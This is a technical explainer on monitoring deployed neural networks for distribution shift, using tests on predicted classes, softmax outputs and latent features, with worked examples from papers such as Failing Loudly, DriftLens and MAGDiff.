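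Suppose a network distinguishes two classes and is right 90% of the time on each. If the classes are equally common, it assigns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 50% of inputs to class one. If class one grows to 80% of inputs, the network assigns 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% to it. An engineer who knows the confusion matrix can reverse this calculation to recover the new proportions from the predictions alone: (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.8. Lipton and colleagues use these estimates to reweight the training data and retrain the classifier.

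A less accurate network gives a weaker signal. At 60% accuracy on each class, the same shift moves the predicted share only from 50% to 56%. In a window of 100 inputs, the predicted share has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so a rise of 24 points stands out, but a rise of 6 could easily be chance. The weaker network would need about 16 times as many inputs to make the shift equally clear. At 50% accuracy, the matrix is not invertible and the predicted share stays at 50% whatever the true proportions are.

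Lipton and colleagues write that **C** is invertible in the typical case where the network predicts each class more often for its own members than for members of any other class. With four or more classes, that condition does not guarantee invertibility. Suppose four classes are arranged in a ring, and the network predicts the right class 40% of the time, each neighbouring class 25% of the time and the opposite class 10% of the time. If the true proportions change from 25% each to 35%, 15%, 35% and 15% around the ring, the network still predicts each class 25% of the time. Accuracy above 50% on every class does guarantee that **C** is invertible.

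The proof also assumes that every class in the new data occurs in the reference data. If motorcycles appear in the new data, a network trained only on cars and trucks may label them "car" and "truck" in the usual proportions, so the predicted shares will not change.

A monitor can turn the comparison into an alarm by counting the predictions for each class and applying Pearson's chi-squared test, as *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) does. The test calculates the count expected for each class in each sample if both samples had the same proportions, then adds up (observed − expected)²/expected. Suppose 500 of 1,000 reference predictions and 74 of 100 new ones are for class one. The statistic is about 21, above the 5% alarm level of 3.84, and the p-value is about 0.000005.

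Lipton and colleagues used a KS test instead, on MNIST handwritten digits. They removed a fraction of the 5s from the training and validation sets but not from the test set, trained a small network, and compared its outputs on the validation and test sets. When they removed nothing, the p-values were uniformly distributed, as they should be if the false-alarm rate is correct. The test's power grew as they trained the network longer. For predicted classes, a chi-squared test is safer, because the result of a KS test depends on the arbitrary numbering of the classes.

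The test can also detect shifts that the theory doesn't cover. Because the network is fixed, any real change in the predicted proportions means the inputs have changed somehow. Outside label shift, however, the inputs can change without changing the predicted proportions.

### Testing the softmax probabilities

A predicted class is the same whether the network gives it a probability of 0.99 or 0.40. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also test the full softmax vector, one class at a time:

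1. Run held-out reference data through the network and store the softmax vectors. Training images are a poor reference because a network is usually more confident on them than on fresh images from the same source.
2. Compute the softmax vectors for the new window.
3. For each class, run a KS test between the stored probabilities of that class and the new ones.
4. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below the Bonferroni-corrected level.

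The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of classes, so an overall level of 0.05 becomes 0.005 per test with ten classes and 0.00005 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For a window of 100 and a very large reference sample, testing 1,000 classes raises the KS distance needed for an alarm from about 0.14 for a single test to about 0.23. Some of that correction is unnecessary because the probabilities in each vector sum to 1. With two classes, for instance, both tests always give the same distance, but Bonferroni still halves the level.

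The softmax test was more powerful than the test on predicted classes in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments. They applied ten kinds of simulated shift to MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tested at the 0.05 level. With 100 new images, the softmax test detected the shift in 47% of cases and the chi-squared test on predicted classes in 22%. With 10,000 images, the figures were 79% and 57%. An MMD test on the softmax vectors did worse than the separate KS tests at every window size. At 1,000 images, it detected the shift in 50% of cases, compared with 70% for the KS tests.

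Label shift alone was one of the harder cases to detect, even though it is the one with a guarantee. When Rabanser and colleagues removed between 10% and 100% of the images in one class, the softmax test detected the change in 7% of cases with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. The guarantee is only that the outputs will change, and the change can be small. If ten classes are equal in size, removing a tenth of one lowers its share only from 10% to 9.1%.

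*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) focuses on softmax tests and feature-based MMD tests because neither requires training another model for each new set of images.

### Predicted classes, probabilities, logits and entropy

Each way of reading the last layer discards some information. Entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, summarizes the uncertainty in a softmax vector as a single number. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. The table uses the logits 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier example.

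| Quantity | Value | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4, 2, 1 | every class score, including the common level | whatever the final layer ignores in the features |
| Softmax probabilities | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | the gaps between the class scores | the common level of the logits |
| Entropy | 0.52 | how widely the probability is spread | which classes hold it |
| Predicted class | class 1 | the winner | the margin and the runners-up |

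Entropy and predicted classes each miss shifts that the other detects. If a stream changes from easily recognised cats to equally easily recognised trucks, the predicted classes change completely but the entropy stays the same. If the images become blurry but the network still predicts the same classes, the entropy rises. The softmax vector reflects both changes, but monitoring it requires one test per class.

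Softmax probabilities also help with rare classes. A network may never choose a rare disease as its top answer, which leaves a row of zeros in the confusion matrix and makes it impossible to invert. But if the network gives the disease a probability of 0.3 for patients who have it and 0.01 for everyone else, the average probability of the disease will still rise when it becomes more common. Lipton and colleagues recommend using probabilities in such cases. The same derivation applies, with average probabilities in place of predicted shares.

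Logits contain the most information, but the extra information may not be useful. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so training does not directly fix the common level of the logits. Experiments are needed to find out whether that level changes under a shift, and their results differ. Almansour and Tonguz scored single aerial photographs by their highest softmax probability and by their highest logit, and got almost identical AUROCs of 0.724 and 0.726.

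Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, found that logits were clearly better than softmax probabilities for detecting shift on ImageNet. They reduced each image to a single score and used a KS test to compare windows of three images with a reference sample of 1,000. One of their scores, the energy, is based on the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Adding 10 to each of the logits 4, 2 and 1 raises that logarithm from 4.17 to 14.17 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. On drawings, origami and other renditions of ImageNet classes, energy reached an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.836 for the highest softmax probability. On photographs of unfamiliar classes, the AUROCs were 0.934 and 0.890.

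Logging the logits is therefore a sensible default, since the other three quantities can be calculated from them later. The softmax test has the longer track record for windows, but adding the energy takes little extra computation and sometimes detects more.

### The coverage-based detector

In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv start from selective prediction, in which a classifier answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs that reach the threshold. If a threshold gives 50% coverage on reference data but only 36% on a new window of inputs, the network is less confident than usual on that window.

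The detector measures confidence as 1 minus the entropy and needs no labels. Its preparation has three steps:

1. Calculate the confidence of every reference input and sort the results.
2. Choose ten target coverages, evenly spaced from 10% upwards and excluding 100%.
3. For each target, find a threshold whose true coverage is almost certainly at least that high. A binary search tries one threshold after another and computes a lower bound on the coverage of each from the number of reference inputs that pass.

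The lower bound comes from the binomial distribution, because each input either passes or fails. It allows for the reference sample passing more often than the population would. The search tries about log₂ *m* thresholds for *m* reference inputs, so the method divides the permitted error probability of 1% by that number. As a result, there is less than a 1% chance that any bound in the search is too high. With tens of thousands of reference inputs, each bound is less than one percentage point below the sample's coverage.

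In use, the monitor stores only the ten thresholds and their bounds. For each window, it computes the share that passes each threshold and records the shortfall if that share is below the bound. The violation score *V* is the average shortfall over all ten thresholds, counting zero for those with no shortfall. A one-sided t-test then checks whether *V* is significantly greater than zero.

Suppose a smaller version has three thresholds with bounds of 90%, 50% and 20%. In a window of 100 images, 88 pass the lowest threshold, 36 the middle one and 13 the highest. The shortfalls are 0.02, 0.14 and 0.07, so *V* is 0.23/3, or about 0.077. The t-test on the 300 pass-or-fail results gives a p-value of about 0.0004, and the monitor raises an alarm.

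That p-value is too small, because the t-test treats the 300 results as independent, but an image that passes the highest threshold must also pass the other two. Averaging the three results for each image first leaves 100 independent values and gives a p-value of about 0.004, ten times larger. The null hypothesis is also flawed, because the bounds limit coverage over the whole population, and a window of 100 unchanged images will often fall below some of them by chance. These chance deviations do not cancel, since *V* counts shortfalls and ignores surpluses.

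The bounds are sound, but they don't guarantee the detector's false-alarm rate. An engineer should run the detector on many windows of unchanged data and set the alarm threshold from the resulting values of *V*.

### The ImageNet experiments

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested the detector on three networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet50, the small MobileNetV3-S and the small vision transformer ViT-T. They split the 50,000 validation images into 49,000 reference images and 1,000 images for the test windows, and repeated the split 15 times. Windows ranged from 10 to 1,000 images.

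They created shifts with random noise, rotations of 5° to 25°, zooming out, and two kinds of adversarial attack, which alter pixels slightly to cause errors. They also used ImageNet-A, which contains natural images that classifiers tend to get wrong, and ImageNet-O, which contains images from outside ImageNet's classes. The weakest noise lowered ResNet50's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points from about 80%, while the strongest lowered ViT-T's accuracy from about 75% to 0.6%.

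The comparison included KS and MMD tests on softmax probabilities and on embeddings, which are latent features from near the end of the network. It also included t-tests on two confidence scores, the highest softmax probability and the entropy. The table gives each detector's AUROC, averaged over the shifts, for telling shifted windows from unshifted ones at window sizes of 10, 100 and 1,000 images.

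| Detector | ResNet50 | MobileNetV3-S | ViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage-based | 0.78 / 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.94 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.95 / 0.99 |
| KS on softmax | 0.61 / 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.90 / 0.98 |
| KS on embeddings | 0.72 / 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.72 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.81 / 0.84 |
| MMD on softmax | 0.54 / 0.73 / 0.85 | 0.75 / 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.58 / 0.75 / 0.93 |
| MMD on embeddings | 0.75 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.67 / 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.80 / 0.77 |
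| Average top probability | 0.56 / 0.77 / 0.88 | 0.58 / 0.86 / 0.98 | 0.67 / 0.89 / 0.99 |
| Average entropy | 0.64 / 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.87 / 0.98 | 0.69 / 0.89 / 0.97 |

The coverage-based detector had an advantage in small and medium windows. With 50 images, it had the highest AUROC on all three networks, between 0.94 and 0.95. With 1,000 images, KS on softmax was just as good. The MMD tests used at most 1,000 reference images because they require a lot of computation. This limit may partly explain why MMD on embeddings stopped improving as the windows grew.

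Scores varied widely between shifts, which the averages don't show. For ImageNet-O and ResNet50, with windows of 10, MMD on embeddings scored 0.96 and KS on embeddings 0.85, while KS on softmax and the coverage-based detector scored only 0.62 and 0.61. With windows of 50, all four scored at least 0.98. The order changed for a weak adversarial attack that lowered ResNet50's accuracy by about 5 points. With windows of 100, the coverage-based detector scored 0.84, KS on softmax 0.72, MMD on embeddings 0.63 and KS on embeddings 0.41. That last score is worse than chance, and some scores fell as the windows grew, so the figures for individual shifts are probably very noisy with only 15 repetitions.

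The experiments measured whether a detector detected a shift, not whether it could distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. Noise that lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and noise that made the classifier useless both counted as shifts to detect. AUROC also does not depend on the alarm threshold, so these results do not show that the t-test's stated false-alarm rate is correct.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also measured running time, using ResNet50 with windows of 10 and a simulated reference sample of a million images. The coverage-based detector took 0.0005 seconds per window, while KS on softmax took 97 seconds, mostly because it processed the whole reference sample again for every window. A KS test needs the reference ECDF only at the values in the window, so a program could sort the reference sample once and look those values up. It would still have to store far more than the coverage-based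 detector's ten thresholds and bounds.

The number of thresholds mattered more than the other settings. A single target coverage performed relatively poorly, ten worked best, and a hundred made the results less sensitive to the permitted error probability. Entropy was a slightly better measure of confidence than the highest softmax probability.

These results are from 2023, and later comparisons have not tested the ranking directly. Dadalto and colleagues used ImageNet and a ResNet-50 but left out the coverage-based detector. Their AUROCs above 0.8 for windows of three are consistent with the lower scores above, because their shifts were stronger. On the drawings and other renditions, the network's accuracy was 36% even when choosing only among the 200 relevant classes. Almansour and Tonguz also left out the coverage-based detector, and their window tests used features from before the last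 layer.

Dadalto and colleagues got their best results by combining 14 scores. They converted each score into a p-value and combined the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. The combination reached 0.943 on the renditions and 0.957 on unfamiliar classes, which is only slightly better than the best single scores, given that it requires running 14 detectors. But it was also less likely to fail badly on any one kind of data.

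### Where last-layer monitoring fails

The same change in the outputs can have different causes. The network in the earlier example is right 90% of the time on each of two equally common classes. If fog makes it label 58% of class-two images as class one instead of 10%, the predicted share of class one rises to 74%, as it did when the true proportions moved to 80/20. But accuracy falls to 66%, whereas it stayed at 90% under the label shift. An engineer who assumed label shift would wrongly calculate proportions of 80/20 and miss the loss of accuracy.

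*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) criticises shift tests for raising alarms about harmless changes. Its alternative, D3M, replaces the last layer with one that produces a probability distribution over logits. For each window, the monitor draws many sets of logits, samples class labels from them, and measures how often each set of labels disagrees with the network's normal predictions. It raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate is unusually high compared with the rates on reference windows.

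D3M therefore measures how easily the network's answers could change, which should track harm more closely than a difference between distributions does. Nguyen and colleagues prove that it detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift and the correct labels. Engineers also cannot add D3M to an existing network without training the special last layer.

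**Confident errors** are harder to detect. Suppose stickers make a traffic-sign network classify every stop sign as a speed limit sign with 0.99 confidence. The confidence scores look normal, so monitoring entropy or coverage would not catch the error. If stop signs make up 2% of the stream, a window of 100 signs contains only about two extra speed limit predictions. A test on predicted classes would probably need several hundred signs to distinguish the missing stop signs from chance variation.

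A shift can make the network more confident than usual. The standard coverage-based detector misses this change because it has only lower bounds, while a KS test could detect it. Bar-Shalom and colleagues describe a version that also has upper bounds, but they did not test that version and did not observe excess confidence in their experiments. Rabanser and colleagues note that it is easy to construct shifts that change the inputs but leave a compressed representation unchanged, and they do not offer their method as a defence against deliberate attacks.

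**Offsetting errors** can hide a serious failure. If the two-class network's error rate rises from 10% to 40% on both classes, the errors cancel and the predicted shares stay at 50/50. The softmax probabilities would show this failure only if the network also became less certain.

Averages of confidence have the same weakness. On ImageNet-O, the t-test on ResNet50's average top probability scored between 0.31 and 0.62 at every window size, so it was little use even with 1,000 images. The coverage-based detector scored 0.99 with 50 images because it compares several points of the distribution and can detect changes that an average hides. In a sample window of 1,000, the usual share of images passed the lowest threshold, but far fewer than usual passed the middle ones.

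Some shifts change the embeddings but not the distribution of classifier scores. For this reason, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a KS test on the scores alongside an MMD test on the embeddings. The MMD test can detect these shifts.

**Tasks without class probabilities** need a different measure of confidence. A network that predicts a temperature or a steering angle usually outputs one number, which doesn't show how certain the network is. A KS test can still compare these predictions with past ones. To measure confidence, Bar-Shalom and colleagues suggest Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times on each input with random units switched off and treats a wide spread of answers as low confidence. They did not test this method.

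Object detection and segmentation, which they also leave to future work, produce class probabilities, but not one vector per image. A segmentation network produces a vector for every pixel, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent. An object detector typically produces a score for each object it finds. If it misses a pedestrian completely, the output may contain no score for that pedestrian, and the remaining scores can look normal.

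## Monitoring latent features inside the network

Latent features can reveal shifts that the outputs miss, but they are harder to test. A ten-class classifier has ten outputs, while its penultimate layer may have hundreds of features and an earlier layer many thousands, so a monitor usually has to condense the features before comparing them.

### From activations to a distance

Most monitors of latent features follow a procedure like this:

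1. Choose a layer of the trained network.
2. Run the reference data through the network and record the layer's activations and the predicted class of each input.
3. Pool the activations so that each input gives one vector of fixed length.
4. Scale the features and reduce their number, often with principal component analysis (PCA).
5. Treat each new window in exactly the same way.
6. Measure the distance between the window and the reference, once for all inputs together and once for each predicted class.

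Comparing features by class helps detect changes that affect only some classes. If there are ten equally common classes and the features of one class move by 2 units, the overall mean moves by only 0.2. But each class has only a tenth of the window's inputs, and the monitor runs ten more tests that can produce false alarms.

**Pooling** combines a layer's outputs into one vector per input. Many layers need this because they produce more than one vector. A convolutional layer produces a stack of maps, and a transformer produces a vector for each word or image patch. Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time*, pool in three ways. For VGG16, a convolutional image classifier, they flatten the last convolutional layer into a list of 512, 4,608 or 8,192 numbers, depending on the dataset. For the text models BERT,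 DistilBERT and RoBERTa and the image model ViT, they take the 768 numbers at a special position that the classifier uses as a summary of the whole input. For the speech model Wav2Vec, they average the vectors over the recording, which also gives 768 numbers.

Flattening a feature map preserves the position of each activation, which averaging discards. If a raindrop on the lens changes one cell of a 4 × 4 map, averaging divides the change by 16. But an object moving from left to right changes the flattened list much more than the average, even though the movement may be harmless.

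**Scaling** does not affect a KS test, which depends only on the order of the values. But features with large numerical ranges can dominate PCA and most distances, including MMD. A common solution is to subtract each feature's reference mean and divide by its reference standard deviation, in both the reference sample and the window. Standardising the window with its own mean and standard deviation would give both samples mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which would remove much of the shift. Another option is to scale each vector to length 1, but this hides a shift that weakens all the activations by the same factor.

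**PCA** keeps only the directions in which the reference features vary most. This makes the later statistics more stable, but a shift can occur in a direction that PCA discards. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 on the reference data. Without scaling, the first component is the first feature, and it retains 99.99% of the variance. If the second feature moves by 3, which is 30 of its standard deviations, the retained component does not change. An engineer can guard against this by also measuring the size of the discarded part for each input and testing that number for a shift.

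### DriftLens

Greco and colleagues present DriftLens, a method that summarises the reduced features by their mean and covariance. They use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, not only for concept shift.

In the offline phase, DriftLens runs the training data through the network. It fits one PCA to all the features and a separate one to the features of each predicted class. It then stores the mean vector and covariance matrix of each reduced set.

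In the **online phase**, it divides the stream into windows of fixed size, applies the stored PCAs, and calculates the same means and covariances for each window. It then measures the Fréchet distance between the window and the reference, which treats both as multivariate normal distributions. If the reference has mean **μ** and covariance **Σ**, and the window has mean **m** and covariance **S**, the distance is

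‖**μ** − **m**‖² + Tr(**Σ** + **S** − 2(**ΣS**)^½).

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power ½ means the matrix square root. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the mean moves from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5, the distance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

The second term responds to correlations as well as variances, although Greco and colleagues describe it as capturing changes in the diagonal of the covariance matrix. If the correlation between two features changes from 0.8 to −0.8 while their means stay the same and their variances stay at 1, the Fréchet distance is 1.6.

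The distance cannot detect a change that preserves the mean and covariance. For example, if a feature changes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 to one that takes the values −1 and +1 with equal probability, the distance is still zero. The assumption that features are normally distributed is also doubtful for a whole window, since a good classifier tends to form a separate cluster for each class. It is more plausible within one predicted class.

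The number of components depends on the window size. A covariance matrix of 768 features needs at least 769 inputs to have full rank, and a comparison by class needs that many for each class. With fewer inputs, the distance is still defined in theory, but calculating it can produce complex numbers. Greco and colleagues therefore keep 150 components for the whole window and 75 for each class, or 25 for both in their audio experiment.

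To allow for chance variation, DriftLens sets its thresholds by drawing 10,000 random windows from held-out test data and measuring their distances from the training data. It discards the largest 1% of these distances and uses the largest remaining one as the threshold. It sets one threshold for the whole window and one for each class.

This procedure allows for the normal difference between training and test features. Betthauser, Chajewska and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Distribution Shifts using Latent Space Representations*, measured that difference on MNIST, using a distance that compares each point with its five nearest neighbours. Distances were mostly 2.80 to 2.84 between random subsets of the training data, and mostly 2.98 to 3.02 between training and test subsets. Their test flagged this as a shift in all 20 runs, although accuracy was 98.4% on the test data and 99.4% on the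 training data. A monitor that compared new data with training data without allowing for this difference could raise alarms constantly.

The thresholds for individual classes are less reliable. The variance of a mean is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so the squared difference in means has ten times as much noise with 20 inputs as with 200. If a class becomes rare, its distance may exceed the threshold even though its features have not changed. Greco and colleagues tested windows with nearly balanced classes and list this as a limitation.

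### How well DriftLens detects shifts

The evaluation covered 17 combinations of network and dataset for text, images and speech. Most of the shifts introduced a class that was missing from training. One set of experiments blurred part of each image, and others changed which kinds of people appeared in each class. For example, the researchers trained an occupation classifier on biographies in which all the nurses were women and everyone else was a man, then added male nurses and women in other occupations.

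Changed inputs, or blurred pixels in the blur experiment, made up 5% to 20% of each shifted window. The researchers compared DriftLens with four detectors that also used the network's features: MMD, KS, Cramér-von Mises and LSDD, which estimates the difference between two probability densities. They scored each detector by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on unshifted windows and its average accuracy on shifted ones. A detector that flags every window scores 0, and one that flags every shifted window and half of the unshifted ones scores 0.67.

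| Detector | Larger datasets and windows | Smaller datasets and windows |
|---|---|---|
| DriftLens | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| MMD | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| LSDD | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| KS | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Cramér-von Mises | 0.55 | 0.40 |

DriftLens was the best detector in 15 of the 17 cases. It did particularly well on news topics and occupations, scoring at least 0.93 on the larger datasets, but its lowest score in that group was 0.38. All the methods detected the blur, but KS and Cramér-von Mises also raised many false alarms in that experiment, especially with larger windows.

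The comparison does not show how much of DriftLens's advantage comes from the Fréchet distance. DriftLens set its thresholds using held-out data, while the other detectors used training data as the reference and a standard p-value of 0.05. The normal gap between training and test features may have caused some of their false alarms. Setting the threshold for a KS or MMD test the same way would make the comparison fairer.

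DriftLens is also fast because it stores only means, covariances and the PCA transformations. With 500,000 reference inputs and windows of up to 10,000, it took at most 0.2 seconds per window on a laptop, not counting feature extraction. At the smaller sizes the other detectors could handle, it was at least five times faster than any of them.

The distance can also indicate how large a shift is and which predicted classes it affects most. In simulated streams where the shift appeared suddenly, gradually or periodically, the rank correlation between the distance and the share of changed inputs was at least 0.85. When the researchers fed pictures of the sea to a ViT trained on other landscapes and on buildings, the distances rose most for the predicted classes "glacier" and "mountain" and hardly at all for "forest".

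To explain an alarm, DriftLens groups the features of each predicted class into clusters and displays the inputs nearest each cluster's centre. In the landscape example, one of the "glacier" clusters consisted of sea pictures. The researchers measured how well the clusters separated old inputs from new ones using purity, the share of inputs that belong to the majority type in their cluster. Purity ranged from 0.73 to 0.92. These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, because a single cluster containing every input in a class would have a purity of 0.9 if a tenth of those inputs were new.

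### MAGDiff

DriftLens compares means and covariances. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) instead starts by building an activation graph for each input, which records how much each neuron in one layer contributes to each neuron in the next. It then reduces the graph to a short list of distances from the known classes and applies KS tests to those distances.

Each connection in the graph has a value equal to its weight multiplied by the activation of the neuron it comes from. In the researchers' example, a layer receives two activations, 1 and −2, and has three output neurons. The weights from the first input neuron are −1, 2 and 3, and those from the second are 0, 4 and −2. The activation graph is therefore

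| From | To neuron 1 | To neuron 2 | To neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input neuron 1 (activation 1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Input neuron 2 (activation −2) | 0 | −8 | 4 |

For each class, MAGDiff averages the graphs of up to 1,000 training images. It compares a new image's graph with the average graph of every class, not only the predicted one. The distance between two graphs is the Frobenius norm of their difference, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. If the average activations for a class are 1 and −1, its average graph has the same first row as the table and a second row of 0, −4 and 2. The only nonzero differences are −4 and 2, so the distance is √20, about 4.47.

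With ten classes, each image gives ten distances. MAGDiff runs one KS test per class, comparing the reference distances with those in the window, and applies a Bonferroni correction for the ten tests.

The graph is not actually necessary for this calculation. The weights are fixed, so the squared distance between an image's graph and a class average is

Σ *c*ᵢ² (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*ᵢ)²,

where *x*ᵢ is the activation of input neuron *i*, *x̄*ᵢ is its class average, and *c*ᵢ² is the sum of the squared weights leaving that neuron. In the example, *c*₂² is 0 + 16 + 4 = 20, and only the second activation differs from its average, by 1, which again gives √20. MAGDiff is therefore a weighted distance between latent features and class means, with more weight on features that strongly affect the next layer. When Arnal and colleagues apply it to the last dense layer, it uses the penultimate features.

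The experiments compared MAGDiff with the softmax KS test on several image datasets and three kinds of shift: random noise, blur, and a random combination of rotation, translation, zoom and shear. The table shows each test's power with 100 images per sample, at the fourth of six shift intensities. The shift affected half of the images for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and all of them for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

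| Dataset | Noise | Blur | Rotation and other geometric changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.3% / 17.6% | 63.1% / 0.3% | 78.5% / 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.1% / 29.9% | 49.7% / 13.9% | 16.1% / 6.7% |
| Imagenette | 22.1% / 3.9% | 29.3% / 4.5% | 9.1% / 3.9% |

MAGDiff had higher power in all nine cases, though geometric changes on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette remained difficult to detect. With 1,000 images, its power on Imagenette was at least 98% for all three shifts, while the softmax test reached only 10% to 27%. (MAGDiff's results for noise on Imagenette are identical at the fourth and sixth intensities for every sample size, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.)

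The softmax test was probably much stricter than its stated false-alarm rate of 5%. On weakly blurred MNIST images, it raised an alarm in at most about 0.1% of trials, even with 1,000 images. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% should have raised more alarms by chance alone. Setting both methods to the same actual false-alarm rate would probably narrow the gap between them.

MAGDiff reliably detected even shifts that barely affected accuracy, such as blur on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. It was no better than the softmax test at detecting label shift, as the researchers expected, because the output already summarises the network's information about the class.

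### Early, middle and penultimate layers

In a network without shortcut connections, each layer depends only on the one before it, so earlier layers contain at least as much information about a shift as later ones.

Early layers can be harder to monitor than later ones because they produce far more values. For a standard 224 × 224 ImageNet input, the first convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 produces 64 maps of 112 × 112 values, or 802,816 numbers, compared with 2,048 at the penultimate layer. Averaging each map leaves 64 numbers but discards most of the spatial detail. Early layers also respond to brightness, edges and texture, so a change in their features may not affect the network's prediction.

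Arnal and colleagues took a small network with three convolutional layers followed by four dense layers, and compared its last three dense layers. The table gives the power of each version, averaged over the shifts and sample sizes.

| Dataset | Softmax | Last dense layer | Second to last | Third to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.1% | 51.9% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 46.2% | 44.9% | 47.6% | 53.7% |

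Power increased with distance from the output on both datasets. On FashionMNIST, the version closest to the output was slightly worse than the softmax test, while the version furthest from it was 7.5 percentage points better. All three versions used features from after the convolutional layers, so the experiment does not show whether power would keep rising with features from the middle or early layers. Greco and colleagues (2025) did not test this either, because they used one layer near the end of each network.

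How a monitor condenses the features may matter as much as which layer they come from. In Bar-Shalom and colleagues' ImageNet experiments with windows of 100 or 1,000 images, KS and MMD tests on embeddings had lower average AUROCs than KS tests on softmax outputs. MAGDiff also starts from features near the output, but reduces them to distances from class means before testing.

The penultimate layer is a reasonable default because it is small and closely related to the network's prediction. An engineer concerned about changes in image quality could add one layer from the middle of the network and split the significance level between the two. More measurements do not always help. Arnal and colleagues combined MAGDiff with the softmax probabilities and got unimpressive results, which they attributed to the stricter Bonferroni correction.

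### Feature collapse

In feature collapse, an unfamiliar object ends up with the same features as a familiar one. This can happen because training does not directly reward a classifier for preserving differences that don't help it tell the known classes apart.

Suppose a network has to distinguish round speed limit signs from triangular warning signs, and all the signs in the training data have red borders. Two numbers describe each sign: its shape *s*, which is 0 for round and 1 for triangular, and its colour *c*, which is 0 for red and 1 for blue. Speed limit signs are at (0, 0) and warning signs at (1, 0). Because colour never varies in training, the network can ignore it without increasing its loss. It might learn the two latent features

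*h*₁ = *s* and *h*₂ = 1 − *s*.

The network then receives a round blue sign. It belongs to neither class, and its description (0, 1) is at distance 1 from the nearest familiar sign. But its latent features are *h*₁ = 0 and *h*₂ = 1, the same as those of a speed limit sign.

If a layer gives blue signs the same features as speed limit signs, no test at that layer or any later one can tell them apart. If blue signs replace half of the speed limit signs, the distributions of the features, logits and probabilities stay the same. If blue signs are added to the speed limit signs, the monitor may detect a change, but it will look like label shift.

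Collapse can also be partial, in which case a large window can reveal a difference that is too small to see in one input. Suppose *h*₁ is *s* + 0.1*c*, and random variation within each class gives it a standard deviation of 0.2. A single blue sign is only half a standard deviation from the average speed limit sign, so it does not stand out. If half of the signs classified as speed limits are blue, their average *h*₁ rises by 0.05, which is about 1.7 standard errors with 50 signs and 3.4 with 200.

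The dog images that Li and colleagues gave their classifier came close to complete collapse. Betthauser and colleagues found a less severe case on MNIST. In one experiment, the training and test data contained all ten digits but in very different proportions, and test accuracy was 90.9%. In another, they had no digits in common, and test accuracy was 0%. Yet the energy distance, a version of MMD, was larger in the first experiment (about 1.98) than in the second (1.40).

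One explanation is that many of the unfamiliar digits landed near the familiar ones. The five-nearest-neighbour distance reversed the order, at about 5.1 and 7.3, so the features still differed at close range. The two experiments used different training data, so the exact distances are hard to compare, but the choice of distance clearly affected which shift appeared larger.

In Greco and colleagues' landscape example, the network classified pictures of the sea as glaciers, but in its latent features they formed their own cluster. The researchers had fine-tuned an existing ViT, and its earlier training on other images may have helped the features preserve this difference.

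Several remedies are possible:

Monitoring an earlier layer can reveal differences that a later layer removes. Arnal and colleagues' comparison of layers partly supports this, but it tested noise, blur and geometric changes rather than unfamiliar classes. In the sign example, an earlier layer would help only if it still responded to colour.

**Training can preserve distances between inputs.** Some networks use residual blocks, which add a correction *g*(*x*) to their input *x*. If training limits *g* so that it changes by at most half as much as its input, two inputs to the block must remain at least half as far apart at its output. Different inputs therefore can't produce the same output, but the guarantee weakens with depth. After ten blocks, the lower limit is 0.5¹⁰, or about a thousandth of the original distance. The guarantee also doesn't apply to layers that reduce the number of features,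 and the method requires retraining the network.

If the network is also trained to reconstruct its input, its features must retain more than the class. But reconstruction preserves only differences that occur in the training data. If every sign in that data had a red border, the network could always paint the border red, and its features would not need to record the color. More varied training data would help both classification and reconstruction.

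### Learning a latent space for the test itself

Another approach is to train a separate representation specifically for detecting shifts, rather than use the features the guarded network learned for its main task. *Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy* (2024) trains a network to summarise all the data from a short period as a single vector, then measures the distance between the vectors of consecutive periods. The network is trained by contrastive learning, which moves related examples closer together and unrelated ones further apart. The method needs no labels, but comparing only consecutive periods may miss slow changes, because each step can be small even when the total change is large.

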